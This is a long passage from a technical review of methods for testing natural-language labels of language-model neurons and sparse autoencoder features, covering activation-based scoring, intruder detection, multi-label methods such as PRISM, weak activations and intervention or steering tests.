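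A direct comparison of the averages supports the same conclusion but is less reliable, because it depends heavily on the features that the filter removed. For SAEs with 65,000 features, sensitivity without labels is about 0.93, while clarity with labels is between 0.29 and 0.46. But the filter removed 51% of the features in SAEs of that size. If all of those had a sensitivity of zero, the overall average would be 0.49 × 0.93, or 0.46, the same as the clarity of the better set of labels. That assumption is extreme, since the filter could remove a feature just for being rare.

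Synthetic data avoids this uncertainty because the researchers who construct it know which features it contains. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the best type of SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88 at detecting the true features, even with no language model or label involved. Linear probes trained on the correct answers averaged 0.97, so the information needed to detect the features was present. SAEs that activated more features at once missed fewer true occurrences but produced more false alarms. The decrease in missed occurrences matches Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity is higher in SAEs with more active features.

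In another synthetic experiment, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some SAE features that were active when one true feature appeared alone became inactive when a second appeared with it, possibly because the mixture pushed them below their thresholds. If this also happens in language models, a correct label could wrongly predict that a feature will be active on text that combines the labelled concept with something else.

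### Scoring features without labels

Tian and colleagues' test still needs a language model to write text. Paulo and Belrose, in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, use only existing excerpts. They argue that a low label score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless, because people may recognise what activates it without being able to describe it in a short phrase.

The paper's main test is intruder detection, the odd-one-out task described earlier, with either a person or a language model as the judge. Four of the five excerpts activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth activates other features but not this one, so a judge who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

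The two researchers served as the human judges for 56 features from SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a very small model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was usually less accurate, but its ranking of the features was similar to theirs (rank correlation 0.85). Llama 3.1 8B scored only 27%, so a weak judge can make good features look meaningless.

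Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that takes less compute, a form of embedding scoring that compares excerpts with each other instead of with a label. Its correlation with the human results was only 0.48, probably because the embedding reflects the subject of the whole excerpt rather than the marked tokens.

In a variant of the intruder test, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the odd excerpt 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. So for many features, the strongly and weakly activating excerpts are different kinds of text. This may be one reason labels written from the strongest excerpts miss more of the weakly activating text.

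Intruder detection can't replace a test of precision. The intruder comes from the excerpts of other features and is usually about something quite different, so a judge can spot it with only a rough idea of the feature. For the "under someone's belt" feature, a judge who thought the feature was just about belts would still spot the intruder easily.

### Results side by side

| Study | Units | Explainer | Test | Result |
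|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* | 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8 | GPT-4 | Sentences written from the label, and corpus text that activates the neuron | Precision 0.64, recall 0.50 |
| Puri and colleagues | 1,000 SAE features, Gemma 2 2B | GPT-4o | Written text against random text; rated natural text | Clarity 0.61, purity 0.73 |
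| He and colleagues | SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o mini | Texts written from the label | 21% and 28% active |
| He and colleagues | SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | GPT-5 | Texts written from the label | 39% and 49% active |
| *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* | Some SAE features, Gemma 2 2B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Search patterns made from the label | F1 of at least 99.5% for about half |
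| Tian and colleagues | 1,347 SAE features with high label scores, Gemma 2 2B | None | New texts resembling active excerpts | 94% of features active on more than half |
| *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* | 56 SAE features, SmolLM2 135M | None | Finding the inactive excerpt among five | People right 65% of the time |

Only the two rows from He and colleagues are directly comparable, because they differ only in the explainer. The GPT-2 XL figures come from the best-scoring 0.6% of that model's neurons, so they can't show whether labels for SAE features are better or worse than labels for neurons. Clarity and the share of active texts both involve written text, but the models, the writers and the treatment of weak activations differ. The search patterns probably favour features tied to particular words. The last two rows measure features, not labels, and Tian and colleagues'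 94% was also calculated after a filter had removed about four-fifths of the sample.

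## Secondary meanings that a single label leaves out

A label can be right about everything it mentions and still leave out part of what activates a neuron or feature. Suppose a corpus has 800 excerpts about subject A and 200 about an unrelated subject B, and a feature activates on all of these excerpts and no others. If the explainer labels the feature "A", precision is 1.0 because every excerpt that fits the label activates the feature. Recall is 0.8 because the label covers only 800 of the 1,000 excerpts that activate it.

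The label's balanced accuracy depends on which activation levels the active test excerpts come from. If they come from the whole range, a scorer that applies the label perfectly accepts 80% of them and rejects every inactive excerpt, for a score of 0.90. If they come from the top of the range, and only A appears there, the score is 1.0. Either score would put the label well above the median in Paulo and colleagues' tests. But on prompts about B, the label is always wrong, and so is any account of the model's reasoning that relies on it.

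### Where a pipeline loses the second meaning

The first loss can occur when the pipeline selects excerpts. Suppose the feature's activations average 10 on meaning A and 6 on meaning B, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of the 40 strongest excerpts then have activations above 13, and the chance that any of them is about B is roughly 3%. The explainer therefore almost never receives an excerpt about B, although the feature's average activation on B is more than half its average on A.

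Sampling from the whole range mostly solves this problem for B, since 40 random active excerpts would include eight examples of B on average. Rarer meanings can still be absent from the sample. If a third meaning appeared in only 2% of the active excerpts, 45% of such samples would contain no example of it.

When the excerpts show both meanings, the explainer has to write one concise statement about what they have in common. It can describe the majority and ignore the rest, or write something vague enough to cover everything. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives examples of vague labels for features that are active on a large share of tokens. For one feature, a language model described excerpts from a single context as mentions of genres, particularly speculative fiction, but described excerpts from different contexts as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

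The scorer usually gets excerpts chosen the same way as the explainer's, so a meaning missing from one set is likely to be missing from the other. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) derived conditions that any measure of polysemanticity should satisfy and checked common SAE metrics against them, using SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. No widely used metric clearly passed, and label scores of the kind Paulo and colleagues use did worse than far simpler measures.

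One remedy is to test whether the label predicts how strong an activation is. Zhang and Wang give the scorer three excerpts, from the low, middle and high parts of a feature's activation range, and ask it to rank them using the label. If A activates the feature strongly and B activates it moderately, but the label is only "A", the scorer can pick out the A excerpt but has to guess the order of the other two, so it gets the full ranking right only about half the time. For 80 synthetic features, the researchers compared each correct label with one that swapped the high and middle activations. Ranking gave the correct label a higher score for all 80, while yes/no scoring did so for at most 22.

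### Meanings that change with the text searched

Even before labelling was automated, researchers worried that a unit's strongest examples could mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of a set of neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who had searched only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

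The full study used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences, which were either those that activated a neuron most strongly or random ones, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the strongly activating sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

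Random directions in BERT's activation space showed patterns just as often as neurons did, in 82% of their sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so those furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so a direction's top sentences are a different group of neighbours in each collection. A shared pattern in the top ten is therefore weak evidence that the direction encodes that pattern.

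The study is small, with 25 annotated sets for neurons, and BERT's neurons, unlike SAE features, are active to some degree on almost every sentence. The patterns may also be fragments of one complicated rule instead of separate meanings. But the labelling problem is the same either way, and sampling from the whole range of activation can't solve it if the corpus contains no text about B.

### Writing several labels for one unit

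The most direct response is to give a unit more than one label. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in three steps:

1. They run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the unit's average activation.
2. They use a small embedding model and a standard clustering algorithm (k-means) to sort the excerpts into five groups by meaning.
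3. Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the 20 strongest excerpts from each group, with brackets around the most active tokens, and writes a label for the group.

OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the five labels. A low value means the labels describe different things. For the description score, Gemini writes ten texts from each label, and the researchers compare the unit's average activation on these texts with its average on 1,000 random texts. They report the AUROC for telling the two groups apart and the difference between the averages in standard deviations.

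The table gives AUROCs from tests of about 60 units from each of four sources. The single labels for GPT-2 XL are OpenAI's, and those for the other sources come from a method that also uses a unit's effect on the output.

| Units | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average label | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
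| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Comparing the best of five labels with a single label favours PRISM, because it gets five chances to succeed. As a control, Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons. The best of five still scored 0.65, slightly more than OpenAI's single labels. The best of five real labels scored much higher, at 0.85, so PRISM does find things that activate these neurons. Its average label is about as good as OpenAI's only label, so having five is a useful gain if they describe different things.

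The results for SAE features show no such gain, perhaps partly because the researchers' AUROC formula gives no credit for ties instead of counting them as half. With SAE features, many pairs probably tie at zero, which would explain how an average could fall below 0.5. These numbers therefore only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that neurons give more reliable interpretations than SAE features.

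Neither score measures recall, which is how much of the text that activates a unit the five labels together account for. The description score measures whether text that fits a label activates the unit. PRISM also always produces five groups, however many meanings the unit has.

Grouping excerpts by overall meaning can separate texts that activate a unit for the same reason. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) groups them by cause instead. The method takes 100 excerpts from the whole range of activation and records which earlier features and attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) contributed to the activation in each. It then groups excerpts with similar contributors. An explainer labels each group and merges the labels into one description.

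On transcoder features of Gemma 2 2B, this produced an average of 1.05 groups per feature in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. These averages are not counts of meanings, because several groups can share one abstract meaning. One layer 12 feature had several groups with no obvious connection until the researchers isolated the tokens that had contributed most. In every group, the feature was active on things that the text had already mentioned or had marked with a word like "the", "this" or "former".

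### How many SAE features have more than one meaning

SAEs reduce the problem. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to write and test labels for random SAE features and random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that the features were significantly more interpretable and more specific than the neurons. Estimates from 2026 of how much of the problem remains vary widely because the studies count different things.

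Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied words with two distinct senses, such as "bank". They counted a feature as blending the senses if its activations on the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. In each layer of GPT-2, 18% to 32% of the features active on such words blended the senses, compared with 19% to 36% in Pythia-410M. Increasing the number of GPT-2 features from 32,000 to 128,000 made almost no difference.

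The researchers think that these features detect a word's form before the model has resolved its sense, and are not mixtures of two concepts. On that view, "the word 'bank'" would be a complete label, and "financial institutions" would miss part of what activates the feature. So whether a feature has a secondary meaning depends partly on how its label describes the first one.

Neuronpedia's label for one of their GPT-2 features is about intensifying adjectives and adverbs that describe sound or scale. But the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "cell".

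Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers sort 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, using excerpts from every quarter of the activation range and labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). By the end, the researchers had classified 45% to 51% of features as well explained and 43% to 46% as active on excerpts with no coherent pattern. The second category probably includes features with several clear meanings, because the scheme had no separate category for them.

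These percentages are rough. Each researcher assigned final categories by hand to only 85 to 106 features, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. One of the paper's authors prepared a reference set with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Against that set, the hand-assigned categories had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29.

Labels may work slightly less well for the features that contribute most to an SAE's activity. In Zhang and Wang's ranking test, which covered more than 600 SAEs, labels for the quarter of features with the largest share of total activation led to a correct ranking 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The gap persisted when the researchers matched features by how often they were active. The test doesn't count meanings, so the gap could reflect additional meanings that the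 labels leave out or simply poorer labels.

### What weak activations mean

In the A and B example, B matters because the feature does respond to it. Researchers disagree about how often that is true of weak activations. These activations could reflect a second meaning that the model uses, noise with little effect on the output, or an SAE that has divided up the model's concepts badly.

The evidence that secondary meanings matter is strongest for neurons. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero and measured the change in the classifier's accuracy and loss on every test image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%. Labelling methods that use only the top hundred or so images therefore miss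 almost all of a neuron's effect.

Each image in the top 0.2% still had nearly eight times the average effect, so strong activations matter more. The total also adds up changes in either direction, so small random changes on thousands of images increase weak activations' apparent share.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron over its whole range as a weighted sum of concepts. With two concepts, the predicted activation on image x is

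s(x) = w₁ · P(dog | x) + w₂ · P(pet | x)

where P is the probability that the concept is present, from human annotations or from a model that matches images with text. They fit the weights on all the training images and then search for a small set of concepts that predicts the activations well. The search stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would improve the predictions too little. In simulation tests, the resulting descriptions scored more than three times higher than existing labels on a measure based on the network's output. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had crowd workers mark which images fit the labels from five methods, and Linear Explanations matched the neurons' activations best. The paper suggests that this is because it was the only one of the five designed to explain the full range.

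These results may not apply to SAE features. Training pushes an SAE's small activations towards zero, so the ones that remain might be more meaningful than a neuron's small activations. But Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature is some evidence that they are noise, since its weakest activations were mostly on text that wasn't Arabic.

There is also good reason to suspect that the SAE itself merges concepts. Mencattini and colleagues show that merging can be the best solution to an SAE's training problem when the concepts often occur together. For example, an SAE might have room for only one feature while the model has two equally strong, unrelated concepts, A and B. A feature for A alone makes an error whenever B is present. A merged feature makes an error whenever only one of the two is present. The merged feature is therefore better if text with both concepts is more common than text with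 A alone.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares a feature that merges separate concepts to an invented word, "sidewalktree". The word is efficient for someone who always sees trees beside sidewalks, but useless for describing a tree on its own. The paper's theory predicts that larger SAEs recover more of the separate concepts. In tests on two models that turn text into numerical summaries, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. The other 30% are candidates for merged features, although some may have failed to match for other reasons.

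A different training method can also separate uses that an ordinary SAE combines. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a feature in an ordinary SAE that was active on "let" when the word introduced a suggestion, moved a discussion on or gave permission. An SAE trained with a penalty on features that other features can reconstruct had a separate feature for each use.

Bad divisions can also leave a feature with arbitrary gaps. A researcher in Kim and colleagues' study found a feature active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. No natural label would predict that exception, and the researcher noticed it only by comparing the two features.

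Three tests would help to separate the explanations:

| Test | The model uses a second meaning | Noise | The SAE divided concepts badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write new text about B | It usually activates the feature | It activates the feature little more often than random text does | It usually activates the feature, perhaps with odd exceptions |
| Set the feature to zero on text about B | Predictions get worse | Predictions hardly change | Predictions get worse |
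| Train a larger SAE, or one with a different random start | A and B stay together | The weak activations fall on different text | A and B get separate features |

To be fair, the second test would need to measure the effect per unit of activation as well as the total effect, because a weak activation adds less to the model's internal activity and should have a smaller effect even if it is meaningful. If the feature is half as strong on B as on A, the 200 excerpts about B make up 20% of the active excerpts but only 11% of the total activation.

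### The cost of longer labels

If B is a real second meaning, the obvious correction is to change the label to "A or B". Recall rises to 1.0, but the scorer can now wrongly accept text for either subject. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of inactive excerpts for each subject in the label, with no overlap, and that the feature is active on one excerpt in 1,000. The last row adds three subjects that the feature does not respond to, as could happen with a method that always writes five labels.

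| Label | Active excerpts accepted | Inactive excerpts accepted | Balanced accuracy | Precision on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 80% | 1% | 0.895 | 7.4% |
| "A or B" | 100% | 2% | 0.99 | 4.8% |
| "A, B, C, D or E" | 100% | 5% | 0.975 | 2.0% |

Adding B to the label is worthwhile for anyone who needs to know everything that activates the feature. The shorter label is more efficient for someone searching ordinary text for examples of the feature. A balanced test doesn't show this loss of efficiency, and the three useless additions barely lower the score on it.

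Longer labels are also harder for people to use. To apply a weighted sum of ten concepts, a reader must estimate ten probabilities, weight them and add them up, which is reasonable for a program but not for someone scanning hundreds of features. Oikarinen and Weng let the user choose between short and complete descriptions by setting how much a new concept must improve the predictions to be included.

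Giving each unit several labels also takes more computing. PRISM needs about nine minutes per unit on one high-end graphics processor, so labelling an SAE with 16,384 features would take about 102 days. Kopf and colleagues tried explainer models smaller than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but these wrote poor or generic labels.

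## Intervention tests

A label can predict exactly when a unit is active but fail to predict the effect of changing it, because the model may not use what the unit encodes. For example, if a neuron is active on every year in a text but no later part of the model uses its output, setting the neuron to zero will not make the model worse at dates.

Intervention tests check whether a model uses a neuron or feature in the way its label describes. Labels did far worse on one such test, Puri and colleagues' faithfulness measure, than on the measures of activation.

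### Swapping activations between prompts

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied an intervention test to GPT-4's 2023 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, whose precision and recall were already poor. The test is an interchange intervention. For a neuron labelled "years", it works like this:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
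2. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but give the neuron the activation recorded in step 1.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in this task.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs on which the swap produces the source prompt's answer. For n pairs of a base prompt b and a source prompt s,

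IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[M(b, with the neuron's value from s) = M(s)]

where M is the model's answer and the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

The year task only illustrates the idea. The experiments covered six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks for each and 256 prompt pairs per task. One number task was to convert miles to kilometres. GPT-2 XL could do every task correctly without an intervention. Many neurons have labels about the same concept (13% of GPT-4's labels were about numbers), so the researchers swapped groups of neurons. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels connected them to the concept, and swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on up to all of them. They compared these groups with random neurons, and with neurons chosen simply for high activation on the concept's tokens and low activation on other tokens.

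On most tasks, the neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random ones. On numbers, the labels beat random choice but did much worse than the statistic. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by the statistic accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The statistic had an advantage because the researchers computed it on the test prompts, but this does not affect the comparison between the labels and random choice.

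The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer in the right way. I would not have expected them to find one. The label "years" means that a neuron responds to years, not that its activation differs between 2000 and 2023. If the neuron is equally active on both, the swap changes nothing, even if the model cannot recognise a year without that neuron. A fairer test of that label would take the source activation from a prompt with no year in it.

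IIA also misses small effects. Suppose the model's score for 2024 is 3 points higher than its score for 2001, and swapping any one of ten neurons reduces the gap by 0.5. After one swap the gap is still 2.5 and the answer is still 2024, so IIA is zero. It takes seven swaps to change the answer. GPT-2 XL has thousands of neurons in each layer, so small individual effects are likely.

Neither point accounts for the labels' poor results on groups of neurons, because the neurons chosen by the statistic did much better on the same test.

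### Intervention scoring and output features

Output features, such as the one in Pythia that promotes female pronouns, are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found another in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model write words associated with reputation. It tends to be active where such a word is likely to come next, but those contexts have no simple pattern, and the feature's detection score was only 0.6. An explainer labeling the feature from its inputs would have to work out why the model predicts a word about reputation, whereas one working from its outputs only has to recognize that the words are related.

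Their intervention scoring gives such features a label of their own and tests it:

1. They collect 40 excerpts that activate the feature and cut each one at the first active token. Ten are for writing the label and 30 for scoring it.
2. They increase the feature's activation and record which next tokens become more likely. Llama 3.1 8B, the explainer, writes a short label from these tokens, such as "numbers".
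3. For each scoring excerpt, Gemma writes up to eight more tokens with the intervention and up to eight without it.
4. The scorer, also Llama 3.1 8B, receives each continuation followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The researchers measure how likely the scorer is to complete the statement with the label.

The score is the average increase in the label's log-probability when the scorer reads the changed text instead of the normal text:

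S = E[log p(label | text with the intervention)] − E[log p(label | text without it)]

If the label's probability rises from 0.5% to 2%, for example, that excerpt contributes log 4, or about 1.4.

A strong enough intervention would make almost any feature look easy to label, because the model would write the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed strength, which they define as the average KL divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities p and the changed ones q:

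D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log[p(t) / q(t)]

The sum runs over all tokens t, and D is zero if the intervention changes nothing. If an intervention raises one token's probability from 1% to 42% and shrinks all the others in proportion, the divergence is about 0.5. Raising it from 1% to 65% gives about 1. The researchers adjusted the intervention on each feature until its divergence was close to the target.

Labels for the trained SAE's features scored higher than shuffled labels and labels for a random SAE, so the score depends on the label. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

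In layer 32, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Fuzzing tested labels written from text that activates the feature, while intervention scoring tested different labels, written from the tokens that the feature promotes. The result therefore does not show that good labels predict effects badly. It suggests that some features that are hard to label from their inputs are easier to label from their outputs. There was little correlation in the early layers or in layer 41, the last one.

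### Matching a label to steered text

To find out whether an ordinary label predicts a feature's effect, researchers have to give that label both kinds of test. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues did this for thousands of features and neurons in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025).

In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five.

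In the output test, the researchers hold the feature at each of four fixed levels while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", which produces 12 short texts. This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to influence what it writes. The researchers do the same with two other features chosen at random. They then give GPT-4o mini the label and all three sets of texts, and ask it to pick the set that matches the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

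They tested labels from activating text and from two kinds of output evidence:

- **Vocabulary projection** multiplies the feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix, the table of numbers that turns its final internal state into a score, or logit, for each token. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
- **Token change** measures how the logits change when the researchers raise the feature on 32 random prompts. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most.

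For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers estimate that both methods need less than a hundredth of the computation needed to collect activating text. They also combined all three sources, either by giving the explainer all the evidence at once or by joining the three finished labels. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels. The table shows the percentage of labels that passed in each of three groups of SAE features. Two groups come from MLP layers (the layers that contain the neurons) and one from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

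| Label based on | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: input | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: output | GPT-2 small, residual: input | GPT-2 small, residual: output | GPT-2 small, MLP: input | GPT-2 small, MLP: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| Token change | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
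| All evidence at once | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| Three labels joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

The margins of error are up to about 3 points. Labels written from activating text score much higher on the input test, as expected. On the output test, labels written from a single source of evidence score nearly the same for these features, whichever source is used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a clearer advantage for output evidence in their main results, which include Gemma 2 2B.

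Giving the explainer all the evidence raised the input pass rate by 6 to 16 points over activating text alone. Some of that gain may be due to a different prompt, because the labels based on activating text were taken from Neuronpedia. Joining the finished labels scored best on the output test for Llama but much worse on the input test, perhaps because some of Gemini's sentences reflected what the feature promotes instead of what activates it.

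The output pass rates overstate how often the judge recognised the right set, because guessing alone would be right a third of the time. If the judge recognises the right set for a share k of features and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/3. On that assumption, the best output result in the table, 55.5%, means the judge recognised the right set for about a third of the features. The 34.0% for GPT-2's MLP features is indistinguishable from chance. Results were better for residual-stream features in the larger models, at up to about 66%, which would mean the judge recognised about half.

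Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels from activating text and from vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma 2 2B features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. One feature is active mainly on text about business and financial competition, and promotes the concept of war. Together, its two labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

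Output evidence can also provide labels for features that were never active on the text searched. The researchers took 1,850 such features of Gemma 2 2B and tested each with about 1,600 prompts based on its output labels and the tokens it promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features at least once. Because each feature was tested with so many prompts, this shows that many of these features can be active, but not that their labels are precise.

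### Separate labels for the two ends of a feature

If a feature's inputs and outputs differ, a single label may have to leave one out. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called DAFI that writes an input label, an output label and a statement of how the two are connected. It runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and revises whatever fails its tests.

DAFI tests the output label on text that already activates the feature. It changes the feature's activation and lists the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. A language model then marks the tokens that fit the label:

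output score = (rises that fit the label − falls that fit the label) / all rises

Suppose the logits of "cute", "lovely" and "table" rise by 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and the logit of "fierce" falls by 1. The label "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely" and scores 3.5/4, or 0.88. The broader label "words for an animal's character" also covers "fierce", so it scores (3.5 − 1)/4, or 0.63.

The input score combines the share of matching texts that activate the feature with the share of similar but non-matching texts that do not. A judge rates the connection between the labels from 1 to 5. These are the results for 250 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, 50 from each layer, with scores for token-change labels on 100 of the same features:

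| Layer | Input score, final | Output score, first attempt | Output score, final | Connection, final | Output score, token change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 3.9 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 3.9 | 0.19 |
| 18 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 4.3 | 0.46 |

From layer 6 onwards, DAFI's first output labels score about the same as token-change labels or only slightly higher, so most of its final lead comes from revision. That lead probably overstates how well the labels would predict new effects. In the procedure as described, DAFI writes an output label from the same kind of token list that it uses to score the label, and it keeps the best attempt. It can also change the prompts and the strength of the intervention, so a score may rise because the evidence became easier to describe.

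For 215 of the 250 features, both the input and output labels passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these features by how the two labels relate:

- In 29%, both labels express the same concept. One feature is active on construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone".
- In 64%, the concepts are different but connected. One feature is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.
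- In 7%, there is no established connection. One feature is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

For about 71% of these features, a correct input label does not fully describe the output. The exact share depends on how broadly one defines a subject, since tourism and tourist destinations could count as one. When two researchers independently sorted 40 features, they agreed on 70% of them.

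### Effects calculated from the model's weights

Token-change labels score lowest in layer 0 and highest in layer 24. *Beyond Activation Patterns* (Liu and Deng, 2026) offers some insight into how features' effects change with depth. Its method classifies features using a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so it needs no text.

They start with the vocabulary projection described above. A feature counts as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. The cut-off for each criterion is the median in one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

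On average, about a quarter of features pass in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and about a fifth in Llama 3.1 8B. These averages mostly reflect the choice of cut-offs. In Gemma 2 9B, the share ranges from 50% with loose cut-offs to 10% with strict ones. The pattern across layers is more robust:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | High (44% in layer 5 of the 9B model) | Low | Rising again |
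| Llama 3.1 8B | Near zero | Rising | Highest |

Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the models' embeddings. Gemma uses the same table to convert tokens into numbers at the input and to score tokens at the output. Features in its early layers resemble input tokens, so they also match output tokens. Llama has separate tables, and its early features match the input table rather than the output table. For an early Gemma feature, an output label based on vocabulary projection may therefore repeat what activates the feature. Liu and colleagues also found that projected tokens in early layers often resemble the activating ones, which is one reason DAFI scores its output labels with interventions.

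Liu and Deng then checked the projections by setting semantic features to zero on the prompts that activate them most. In Gemma 2 9B, this changed the logit of a feature's top token by a median of 1.4 in layer 5, 0.8 in layer 20 and 7.1 in layer 40. In Llama, the median rose from 1.2 in layer 16 to 4.6 in layer 30. So Gemma's early features do have some effect on the tokens they match.

Removing a comparison feature that had failed all three criteria changed the same logit by a median of no more than 0.13 in any layer. This comparison favours the semantic features, because the logit was for the semantic feature's own top token and that feature was at its peak activation. The researchers matched the comparison features on the length of their direction but do not report matching them on activation. However, removing a semantic feature also changed the next-token probabilities as a whole much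 more than removing a comparison feature did.

Many of the features that fail the semantic test may have effects that their top tokens don't reveal. For instance, some features influence which earlier tokens an attention head takes information from. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should direct a head's attention to a few targets, and removed them on real prompts. The median effect on the head's attention was at least 43 times that of removing a comparison feature, and at least 9 times for features that should attract attention. A label based on promoted tokens wouldn't describe this role, and a test based on generated text would detect it only indirectly.

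### How intervention tests can mislead

Interventions are often too strong, which degrades the generated text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised their maximum KL divergence from 0.5 to 1, pass rates stayed similar but the text became more degenerate. In Liu and colleagues' steering experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the text was mostly repeated tokens once the steering factor reached 3.

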